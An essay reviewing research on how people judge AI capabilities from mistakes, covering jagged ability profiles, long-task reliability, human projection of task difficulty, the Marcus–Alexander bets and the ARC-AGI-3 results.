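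We need to know whether tasks that are easy for people are also easy for models before we can infer from a silly mistake how well a model handles tax law. *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* aims to put models, people and benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty. According to the paper, some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, which breaks the scale, so it also tries using four scales instead. The common factor behind models' scores may also partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* takes the strong agreement between popular benchmarks as a sign that many of them measure the same thing, so they may leave out abilities on which models are weak.

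### The jagged profile

Researchers call a system's abilities jagged if it does well on some tasks that people find hard and badly on some that people find easy. For example, in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for a web page on which a user could practise three chess positions, each winnable in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, which a novice programmer might struggle to do. But they often supplied impossible positions, such as one in which it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The program had already loaded a chess library that could have caught the error.

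Newer models have replaced all three, and Mineault and colleagues expected that somebody might fix this particular fault before their paper appeared. They use the fault to illustrate a general explanation. Developers train models mostly on things people have written or recorded, and that material contains the results of human thinking but seldom the thinking itself. For example, someone who builds a chess page checks and corrects the positions but publishes only the finished page. The term "cognitive dark matter" refers to mental functions that strongly affect what people do but are hard to infer from what they leave behind. Examples include noticing one's own mistakes, abandoning a strategy that isn't working, and common sense about other people.

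If this is right, progress should be fastest where training data and tests are plentiful. Following an earlier scheme, Mineault and colleagues sorted mental functions into three tiers by how well AI has mastered them. They found that leading developers' published tests rarely cover the functions in the tier AI has mastered least. Large brain-imaging datasets also concentrate on vision and language, which they count as mastered. They propose training models on records of how people think, such as eye movements, spoken commentary on a problem and brain activity.

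The explanation is plausible, but these surveys are weak evidence for it. Developers and brain researchers may both have started with what is easiest to measure, and models may be weak in other areas for a different reason. Moravec's explanation, that some skills evolved for far longer than others, also predicts a jagged profile. Claude Fable 5's failures on easy problems that require repeated looking also make it hard to count visual perception as mastered. Training data contains plenty of pictures, so a shortage of data could explain these failures only if something more specific is missing, such as records of people looking at a picture repeatedly.

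People learn to check a chess position before they learn to program a chessboard, so we expect a programmer to be able to do both. On Mineault and colleagues' account, a model's success at one task is evidence about another mainly to the extent that similar training covered both. If a model fails to check chess positions, we should therefore doubt that it will check its arithmetic, but our opinion of its code should barely change.

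### From short tasks to long ones

Employers usually assume that someone who is reliable in small jobs can take on a bigger one. Researchers can test this assumption for AI models. They measure a programming task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then find the length at which a model succeeds half the time and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Mineault and colleagues used the ratio of the 80% length to the 50% length to work out how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

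The simplest possibility is that a model has the same chance of a fatal error at every step. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. This falls to 0.8 at log 0.8 / log *p* steps and to 0.5 at log 0.5 / log *p* steps. Dividing the first number of steps by the second cancels *p* and gives log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 0.32. The ratio is therefore the same for any model with a constant error rate, however high or low that rate is.

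Toby Ord had observed earlier that models' results fitted a constant error rate. Mineault and colleagues compared models and people using a ratio that is lower when success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. It was about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, and 0.04 for people. Success would fall more slowly if a model or person that had got through the early steps were less likely to fail at the later ones.

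Suppose three candidates each complete 80% of one-hour tasks and have these three ratios. If their success follows a Weibull curve, a standard formula for risks that change over time, they should do very differently on longer tasks.

| Candidate | Ratio | Length completed half the time | Success on 10-hour tasks | Success on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | 0.32 | 3 hours | 11% | 0.01% |
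| Recent model | 0.2 | 5 hours | 32% | 5% |
| Person | 0.04 | 25 hours | 61% | 44% |

The same record on short tasks is much better evidence of long-task ability in a person than in a model. A manager who gives a model a week's work because it did as well as a new employee on one-hour jobs will probably be disappointed. Models can still do some long tasks, and between GPT-4 and Mythos, the length of task completed half the time rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours. But the ratio hardly changed, so Mineault and colleagues think developers have made errors rarer without changing how models deal with them.

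One hypothesis is that the human ratio comes from learning during a task, sudden insight, and above all noticing and correcting errors. The extra training that developers began giving models with GPT-4 may have supplied some of these abilities. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also lower the ratio. Suppose a model never recovers from an error, and its error rate stays constant throughout each task. If it reaches a 50% success rate at one hour on half of the tasks and at 20 hours on the other half, the ratio for all the tasks together would be about 0.21, close to the figure for recent models.

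If a model is much better at some tasks than others, the long tasks it completes are mostly the ones it is good at, so its success rate falls slowly with length even if it never corrects an error. The human figure has a similar weakness if it combines people of different skill. The ratios still describe how success varies with length across the tasks in the test, but uneven skill could produce the recent models' ratio as easily as an ability to recover from mistakes. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could plant an error halfway through a task and see whether the model finds it.

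### Easy mistakes and hard successes

Most people never see a correlation or a survival curve for an AI system and judge it from a few answers. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people do this with a rule they use to judge each other. The rule assumes that whoever is being judged has some level of ability and that each task has some level of difficulty, and it treats failure on an easy task as stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one.

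The rule works well for human exams. Suppose a strong student passes an easy question with probability 0.95 and a hard one with probability 0.30, and a weak student passes them with probabilities 0.70 and 0.05. If a teacher starts at 0.50 that a student is strong, the usual odds calculation gives these results:

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| After a failure | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| After a success | 0.58 | 0.86 |

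These figures depend on how easy or hard the questions are for the particular student being tested. Dreyfuss and Raux hypothesize that people rely on how hard a task is for humans even when they are testing a machine. They call this human projection.

One study used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school exam. The version of ChatGPT available in August 2023 got 82% right, against 67% for adults recruited online, and it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty. Other participants predicted how well either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. For every ten-point drop in the percentage of people who solved a problem, they lowered their predicted success rate by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT, although the right adjustment for ChatGPT was roughly zero.

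Participants also saw how the candidate did on one problem, then revised their prediction for another. As expected, they lowered it more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and raised it more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one. The model is long out of date, so its flat profile isn't evidence about current systems. The experiment still shows how people reason when they have little other information.

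In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux used Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. They collected pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same question in different words and Dewey had misunderstood both times. Parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but considered one a more reasonable misunderstanding. For example, if someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is useless but related, whereas advice on baby food is bizarre.

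About 450 parents or expectant parents saw the reasonable mistakes and about 450 saw the bizarre ones. The bizarre mistakes lowered estimates of the chatbot Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw the bizarre mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% went on to use Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the other group, but that is perhaps six people against 15, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

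Dreyfuss and Raux regard the larger loss of trust as a mistake, because most of Dewey's answers are very useful. This shows that people who gave up on Dewey were too pessimistic, but it doesn't quite show that a bizarre error deserves no more weight than a reasonable one. To establish that, researchers would have to compare many chatbots to see whether those that make bizarre errors are less accurate overall. Such chatbots might well be less accurate, and a parent who has seen only a few conversations can't know.

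### An experiment that found no clear difference

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected the same reaction but mostly didn't find it. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each person watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

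More failures led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen failures on hard ones bid 25, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The study can't rule out a modest effect on bids. Given its margin of error, the true difference between easy and hard failures could be nothing or about three cents, which is as large as the effect of two additional failures. Failures on easy diagrams did significantly lower people's expectations of AI in general, and participants who rarely follow news about AI showed signs of an effect on bids.

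The two studies also differ in ways that could explain the results. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw a single result on a mathematics problem, or a few conversations, and had to guess the rest. Anthis and colleagues' participants saw ten attempts in order of difficulty, followed by a summary, so they could learn where the tool failed without relying on what people find hard. The easy and hard diagrams were similar, with three to seven boxes in a row and sometimes a branch, so a tool that fails on a three-box diagram may seem less strange than one that confuses car seats with baby food.

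Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's willingness to rely on a tool depends on how clearly they can see where it works. A calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, yet people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do.

### Algorithm aversion

Older research found that people often abandon a simple forecasting or advice program after seeing it make even a minor mistake, and judge it more harshly than they would a human adviser. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Other studies have found that people trust a program's judgement over a person's or fail to notice its errors.

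High expectations could lead people to rely on an AI system before seeing any results, and also to lower their opinion of it more when it makes a mistake. For *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions in January 2023 and estimate how another person or an AI system had done. Without any feedback, participants expected another person to get 0.8 more questions right than they had themselves, and an AI system to get 3.0 more.

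Losing more trust in a program than in a person can be rational. A human adviser who makes an embarrassing mistake will probably take care not to repeat it, whereas a program may repeat it every time the same case comes up. But this reaction leads to worse advice if the program is still more accurate overall than the adviser who would replace it.

Other evidence suggests that people often react too weakly to failures. In the diagram experiment, someone who expected the observed failure rate to continue should have bid up to 45 cents after one failure in ten and up to 25 cents after five. The average bid fell by only six cents, rather than 20. Participants had to write their own instructions, which may explain why they bid so little after a single failure, but the small drop suggests that they didn't take the failures fully into account.

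In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants used a simulated AI system to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, and repeatedly estimated its accuracy. They moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required.

### How far people carry a result

People generalise from a single answer to only some other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then estimated the chance again. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

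For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. For example, a right answer about a television comedy had no effect on whether they thought a model could do arithmetic. Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. A program that Vafa and colleagues trained to imitate the participants predicted an average chance of a change of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. We would expect this difference if people assume that a model is competent, because a wrong answer would then surprise them more.

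People were often wrong about when a correct answer to one question predicts a correct answer to another. Meta's Llama-2, for example, correctly tracked which footballer ended up in which position after a series of swaps, then failed a nearly identical problem. Seeing the first answer had made people more confident that it would get the second right.

In Kelly and colleagues' trivia study, people expected an AI system's scores on art history, video games, cities and mathematics to rise and fall together much more than another person's would. They still expected this after seeing the system's scores on up to 16 sets of questions, even though its strengths and weaknesses were about as uneven as the person's. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

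However, the AI system in that study combined several models. Kelly and colleagues chose a model for each topic to match the human participants' accuracy, which partly explains why the system's performance was uneven across topics. Across real models, scores on different benchmarks correlate more strongly than people's scores do, so the participants' initial expectation wasn't foolish, though they were slow to learn about this particular system.

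Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs also carry over between quite different tasks. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy at one task was ten points higher started the next task with an estimate three to four points higher. The researchers expected rational users to start afresh with each task, since accuracy may vary. But that would only make sense if accuracy at one task were no guide to accuracy at another. If the correlation between AI systems' accuracy at the two tasks were 0.35, and accuracy varied equally across systems on both, carrying over 3.5 points in ten would be exactly right.

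Carrying a result over to other systems is harder to defend. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which bad results from one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Such reluctance could be reasonable for two models built in the same way from similar data, but not for a chatbot and a weather forecast.

### When a better model leads to worse decisions

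These habits matter because people decide which tasks to give to an AI system. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do advanced calculus but not introductory calculus. A user who notices that the first does only arithmetic will use it only for that and get no wrong answers. A user who sees the second solve an advanced problem will trust it with introductory ones too. If she uses it equally for all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong, even though it is the more capable model.

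They then estimated how well eight real models matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight, at 0.57 out of 1, when a missed opportunity was as bad as a wrong answer. It scored lowest, at 0.379, when wrong answers were so harmful that people would use a model only if they were 99% sure it would answer correctly. But the top score in that condition, from the much smaller Alpaca, was only 0.392. Because this gap is small and the estimates come from the program trained to imitate people, the result is at most a hint that more capable models cause overconfidence.

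Dreyfuss and Raux had participants choose whether to assign mathematics problems to people or to an AI. People scored 78% on the easy problems and 23% on the hard ones, while the AI scored 66% on both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants made 60 practice decisions and learned whether each answer was right, then made a final choice for ten problems of each type.

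When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants gave it every problem and 55% found the best policy, which was to give it only the hard ones. When the researchers described it as a black box, only 15% gave it every problem and 73% found the best policy. People who assume that AI finds the same problems hard as humans do have trouble accepting that policy, because they expect an AI that beats people at hard problems to beat them at easy ones too. In this case the mistake did little harm. Giving the AI every problem would yield about 13.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best policy and 10.1 for not using the AI at all.

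General experience with AI may not stop people from expecting it to choose as humans do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to predict how OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose for a user in problems about risk, patience and generosity. The predictions were much closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's, and each person's predictions resembled their own choices. People who had used AI more were no more accurate. The problems concerned preferences and had no right answers, so the result may not apply to predictions of AI's ability.

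### When human difficulty is a good guide

Projecting human difficulty onto a model is reasonable when the same thing makes a task hard for both. People and models are both more likely to make mistakes in longer sums and chains of reasoning, and both have fewer chances to learn obscure facts, which appear less often in books and conversation. Someone who sees a model fail a short problem therefore has good reason to expect it to fail longer problems of the same kind. This was true of the diagram tasks and the Tower of Hanoi.

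We can also reasonably give some weight to what people find hard when we know nothing about how a system's difficulties compare with ours. In the earlier example, failing an easy question lowered the teacher's credence that a student was strong from 0.50 to 0.14, and failing a hard one lowered it to 0.42. Suppose there is an even chance that an unfamiliar machine finds the same questions hard as people do. If it doesn't, human difficulty makes no difference to it, and it passes any question with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. Given this uncertainty, an easy failure should lower the credence that the machine is strong to 0.22, and a hard one to 0.37. The easy failure still counts for more, but the difference is smaller.

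The people who predicted ChatGPT's answers behaved roughly like this, since they gave human difficulty about half as much weight for ChatGPT as for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection may come from limited information rather than a simple bias. That explanation is weaker for the participants who gave the AI every problem after 60 rounds of feedback.

Predicting a model's abilities from human patterns is misleading when two abilities, such as counting and algebra, go together in people but not in the model. A user can check for this by giving the model a few dozen of her own tasks, from trivial to difficult, and seeing whether it fails more often on the ones she finds hard. If it doesn't, she should treat its next mistake on an easy task as about as much evidence about its other abilities as any other mistake.

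Developers could also make models fail in more human ways. Interviewed for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), Raux suggested that training should give more weight to the mistakes that most damage users' trust. Mineault and colleagues likewise hope for systems whose failures people can anticipate and detect. But removing a chatbot's strangest errors would help users predict its failures only if the remaining errors occurred where users expected them. Otherwise its errors would be just as unpredictable but sound more sensible, and a parent would find it harder to notice that Dewey had answered the wrong question.

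## What to infer when failures are later fixed

When developers remove a model's strangest errors, they also remove the examples that critics relied on. Alexander took such fixes as a sign that the errors had never revealed a missing faculty. Marcus thought that a better imitator would make fewer errors and still lack a world model. Enough time has passed since their 2022 exchange to check how its examples and bets turned out.

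### The fate of the old prompts

Marcus published his first list of failures, from GPT-2, in January 2020. In GPT-2's continuations, two trophies plus another made five, and someone who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. In *My Bet*, Alexander tried nine of these prompts on the June 2022 version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. That version also got four of the six prompts right that the first GPT-3 had failed, though the success rate on Davis and Marcus's full set had risen by only five percentage points. Davis and Marcus added that a fix may not last, because nobody checks that later versions still solve what earlier ones solved.

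OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that the model correctly answered all 15 prompts from Alexander's essay, including the one about the lawyer's bathing suit. The person who ran the test first told GPT-4 to keep its answers short, and also marked them. The test covered only a few of the 80 or so examples in Davis and Marcus's set.

New failures turned up as quickly as old ones were fixed. Marcus complained that GPT-4 couldn't understand the word "third". Readers who tested this found that GPT-4 could pick the third item in a list and the third digit of the third three-digit prime, but named the wrong word when asked for the third letter of the third word of a sentence. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, called the model a very substantial improvement, but after setting it 21 new reasoning problems, he concluded that it couldn't reason.

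So Alexander was right that the particular mistakes would go away, and Marcus was right that testers would easily find more in GPT-4.

### The image bet

In June 2022, Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that within three years AI would be able to combine several things in a picture exactly as a prompt asked. One of the five prompts was for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven perches on a woman's shoulder and holds a key in its mouth. Another was for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. A model would make ten images for each prompt, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the scores.

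| Date | Model | Prompts right | Marked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

The writer Gwern, whom both sides had accepted as judge, agreed that Alexander had won. But the failures took longer to fix than many people expected. Alexander had claimed victory in September 2022, after he counted three successes, but Surge AI's staff found one. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows that 85 forecasters put the chance of a win in 2023 at 90%, but no model won the bet that year.

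In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result of the bet but not the suggestion that AI had mastered building wholes out of parts. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. He also pointed out that the prompts in the bet had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their models on them or on similar pictures.

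GPT-4o's results don't fit that explanation very well. Marcus reports that it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which wasn't in the bet but is about as complicated as the prompts that were. Alexander reports that it failed to draw a fox wearing lipstick, holding a red basketball and reading a newspaper about the bet, with a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. GPT-4o succeeded on a short prompt with a new combination and failed on a long one taken mostly from the published prompts, which suggests that the number of details caused the failure. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each detail right, it will draw a scene with four details correctly 66% of the time, and one with twelve details only 28% of the time. A few prompts aren't enough to establish this, though, and Marcus's prompts also included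 things that look unlike any normal dog or bicycle.

Image models have improved since Marcus wrote about their weaknesses in his 2022 essay *Horse Rides Astronaut*. Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. A critic could still find fault with the astronaut's strangely long, gripping toes.

### Four fixed out of six

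The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for estimating the chance of another success from a short record. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the estimate is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that we began by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, and that the next trial resembles the earlier ones. With four of Alexander's six prompts fixed, it gives a 5/8 (about 63%) chance that the next version will fix the next failure on a critic's list. Counting the half-credit he gave the bathing-suit answer raises the chance to 69%.

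Suppose that Marcus publishes 20 failures, and each independently has a 5/8 chance of being fixed in the next version. We should expect the new version to fix 12 or 13 of them. If the rate is exactly 5/8, the chance that it fixes all 20 is 0.625²⁰, about 1 in 12,000. But six prompts are too few to estimate the rate well, and it could be much higher. If we average over all the rates that fit Alexander's record, the chance of 20 fixes rises to 1.2%. On either calculation, at least one failure will almost certainly remain.

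Someone who looks for failures that have been fixed and someone who looks for failures that remain will therefore both find what they expected. This is why Alexander turned down Marcus's bet about GPT-4.

If each new version has a 5/8 chance of fixing each remaining failure, there is an 86% chance that none of the original 20 will be left after five versions. But testers keep writing new questions, so we can infer little from the mere existence of failures and much more from how hard they are to find. Marcus relied on this in 2025 when he wrote that he had found half a dozen clear mistakes by GPT-4o in under an hour, and predicted that such mistakes would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. If half of a tester's questions produce a failure, finding six takes about 12 questions; if one in a hundred does, it takes about 600. A record of how many questions testers needed for each new model,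 and for people, would be more useful than another list of mistakes.

Marcus had already written in 2022 that the question was whether the "general phenomena" would recur, not whether models would still fail on the particular strings he and Davis had tested. He listed six kinds of error: mistakes in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, losing track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. He wrote that he could retire if language models ever stopped being weak at understanding the world.

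This is a better standard than any list of prompts, but it should require errors to become as rare as they are in people, not to vanish, because people also make mistakes in social and practical reasoning. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* ends by asking Marcus for prompts that would make GPT-4 look foolish and mostly still work on GPT-5. One reader added that if a class of problems stays hard, someone should be able to build a test on which models keep struggling. Testers could write new questions of Marcus's six kinds for each generation of models and give the same questions to people. The models' failure rate should keep falling towards the human rate if Alexander is right, but level off well above it, even as their other scores rise, if Marcus is right.

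### Why a failure goes away

A model may now answer a question it once failed because it has gained a general ability, because its developer trained it on that question, or because it has tools or reasoning time that it lacked before. Alexander gave an example of a fix that would show very little. If you typed "Hello" an hour into a conversation with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, it would greet you as if the conversation had just begun. A new version might ask why you were saying hello again, but it would still have nothing like human intelligence.

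When a model later gets a published example right, outsiders can't easily rule out that it was trained on that example. When OpenAI released GPT-4, Marcus complained that nobody could explain the model's successes or predict its failures because the company hadn't disclosed the training data. There is some evidence against this explanation for the old prompts. Alexander paired each GPT-2 prompt he tried with a similar one of his own, and found no sign that OpenAI had added the answers by hand. One reader reworded a couple of the prompts for GPT-4 and got equally good answers. Another pointed out that the essays about these prompts mostly quoted GPT-3's wrong answers, so a model that copied the essays should have repeated the mistakes.

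Rewording a question may not be enough, however. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, Marcus described a 1998 experiment in which he trained small neural networks to copy even numbers written in binary, which all end in 0. The networks could copy some even numbers they hadn't seen, but failed on odd ones. He thinks language models have the same weakness, and work well only close to their training data. If he's right, more data will fix failures close to that data but not the more distant ones. To detect this, a tester needs a question that differs from the training examples in a way that more examples of the same kind wouldn't cover, as odd numbers did in Marcus's experiment.

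Some failures are fixed by giving the model time to reason. In 2022 people found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's scores on some tests. The method failed the first time Davis tried it, when he asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3 reasoned that a new cow must be born, which takes nine months, and answered "nine months". Developers have since trained models to reason at length, with much better results. Early in 2025, Marcus asked the free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-4o, for a table of all the US states, and it left several out. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 listed all 50.

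Tools help only if a model uses them. Davis and Aaronson (2023) gave GPT-4 access to the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha, or to a program for running code, and set it new science and mathematics problems. GPT-4 often didn't use the tool.

The three explanations predict different results on further tests.

| Explanation of the fix | Published question | New question of the same kind | New question, without tools or time to reason |
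|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the example | Right | Usually wrong | Usually wrong |
| Tools or reasoning time | Right | Usually right | Usually wrong |
| A more general ability in the model | Right | Usually right | Usually right |

All three explanations predict a correct answer to the published bathing suit question, so another correct answer would do little to distinguish between them. More than one may be true.

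If developers fixed most failures by training models on the failed examples, that would support Marcus. If they fixed them by giving models tools and better reasoning, both men could claim some credit. Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules, and a model that writes a program to count letters is a step in that direction. Alexander could reply that the language model wrote the program and decided when to use it.

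Some mathematicians have tried to rule out the possibility that a model has already seen the answers. Nature describes their test, First Proof, which uses research questions that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. But in a trial round in February 2026, anyone could run their own AI system on the ten problems, and the organisers couldn't check whether people had helped. Scientific American's *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet* reported mixed results and said it was too soon to tell how many problems AI had solved alone.

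### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation builds tests that people find easy and AI systems find hard. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The best AI score the foundation reported rose from 0.50% at release (*ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026, revised in April) to 30.16% in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7% on 3 September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

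Astra got another score on the same day, 99.9%, with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because it comes from a standard harness that doesn't favour any developer. The model was the same, so the gap of 37 percentage points comes from the harness. But a special harness can't explain the rise to 62.7%. Memorised solutions can't easily explain it either, because the foundation scores models on games it doesn't publish. OpenAI could still have trained Astra on similar games, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether the rise came from such training or from a more general ability.

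Training on similar games affects how far a rapid rise in performance should change anyone's mind about the scaling hypothesis. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in the hypothesis, and thinks such a rise had a probability of 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false. Seeing the rise should increase their credence to 0.86. If training on similar games makes the rise more likely even when the hypothesis is false, with a probability of, say, 0.15 instead of 0.05, their credence should increase only to 0.67.

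*GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) says that the model "saturates" the test, meaning that its score can hardly improve. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra has artificial general intelligence. Both statements can be true, because a test can stop being useful without having covered everything that matters.

The foundation also says that people can solve 100% of the games, but it gave each game to ten people and kept only the games that at least two of them solved completely. The average person may do much worse. On the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, at least two people also solved every task, but the average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI’s o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. So 62.7% on the newer test may be closer to an ordinary person's performance than the 100% figure suggests.

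In March 2026, a score of 0.50% was good evidence that the models available then couldn't learn an unfamiliar game by playing it. Anyone who concluded that language models in general couldn't do this had to reconsider within six months.

### Simple problems that 2026 models failed

In 2026, models still fail some problems that most people find easy. These include the car-wash question, the impossible plans that Claude Opus 4.7 failed to spot nearly half the time, and the visual problems on which Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

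Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models also struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. Improving this way is harder than answering the car-wash question, but people learn from experience all the time.

These results came before GPT-6 Astra, so the newest models may not fail the same problems. Judging by the record since 2020, most of these failures will probably disappear and testers will find others. The visual problems are the most interesting to follow because the gap between the model and people was so large and nobody had chosen the questions individually to trick a particular model.

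### The Marcus–Brundage bet

One bet that is still open has a test set in advance. In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. If a panel of judges decides that AI has succeeded, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000.

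The bet is still open. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. At the end of that year, *2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task, but not four of the tasks. This was one observer's opinion, and models have improved a great deal since.

A win for Marcus would not show that AI is less intelligent than an ordinary person. He and Brundage describe four of the tasks as ones that ordinary adults can do, two as needing an expert, and four as challenging even for the most proficient people alive. A system that could do everything an ordinary adult or an expert can do would complete six tasks, and Marcus would still win. A win for Brundage would be much more informative, and both men agree it would be strong evidence of general ability.

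### When it is fair to change the test

Defenders of AI often accuse critics of moving the goalposts by producing a harder test each time a system passes one. Marcus denies this and says his own have stayed where he and Davis put them in *Rebooting AI*. He has a good case for one test. In 2014 he proposed that an AI system should watch a new film and answer questions such as why a line is funny, and he used almost the same challenge in his bet with Brundage ten years later. But his other examples have become more demanding, going from knowing not to wear a bathing suit to court, as any adult does, to winning a Nobel prize, which hardly any adult can do.

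People sometimes have good reason to drop a test that a machine has passed. Alexander recalls that in 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat a grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it would rather write poetry. IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion, but it couldn't play draughts. Its engineers knew how it chose its moves, so they could see that a machine could play superb chess without general intelligence. Hofstadter had been wrong about what chess requires, and it would have been silly to keep using chess as a test of general intelligence.

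A critic who stops trusting a test must also reconsider earlier failures on it. Suppose the critic first thought that a model with some ability would pass with probability 0.9 and one without it with probability 0.1. When one model failed, the critic's credence that it had the ability fell from 0.30 to 0.05. Later a new model passes, and the critic decides that even a model without the ability would pass with probability 0.8. With 0.8 in place of 0.1, the old failure should have lowered the credence only to 0.18, so it is evasive to discount the pass and still give the old failure its original weight.

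Dropping a test only because a machine has passed it is also evasive. The critic should be able to explain how a machine could pass without the ability, as people could when Deep Blue won at chess, or to show that the machine fails when the questions change. If the critic can't do either, the pass should count.

A reader of *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* defends critics on different grounds. Nobody has an exact definition of people's flexible intelligence, the reader argues, so we can only keep looking for important abilities that a model lacks. As long as testers keep finding some, it is reasonable to say that general AI hasn't arrived. This seems right if the abilities really are important and critics become less confident as missing abilities get harder to find.

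Defenders can move goalposts too. When Alexander went from five pictures to mastery of combining parts, he claimed more than the bet had tested.

### Whether human-level intelligence is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They write, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that some artificial systems are clearly generally intelligent once we make fair comparisons and avoid anthropocentric bias.

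Johnson, in an article from the University of California, proposes three increasingly demanding levels of evidence for general intelligence instead of a single decisive test. The lowest, which Johnson associates with Turing's test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results in olympiads, problem-solving at the level of a PhD in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Johnson concludes that the best language models meet the first two levels, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

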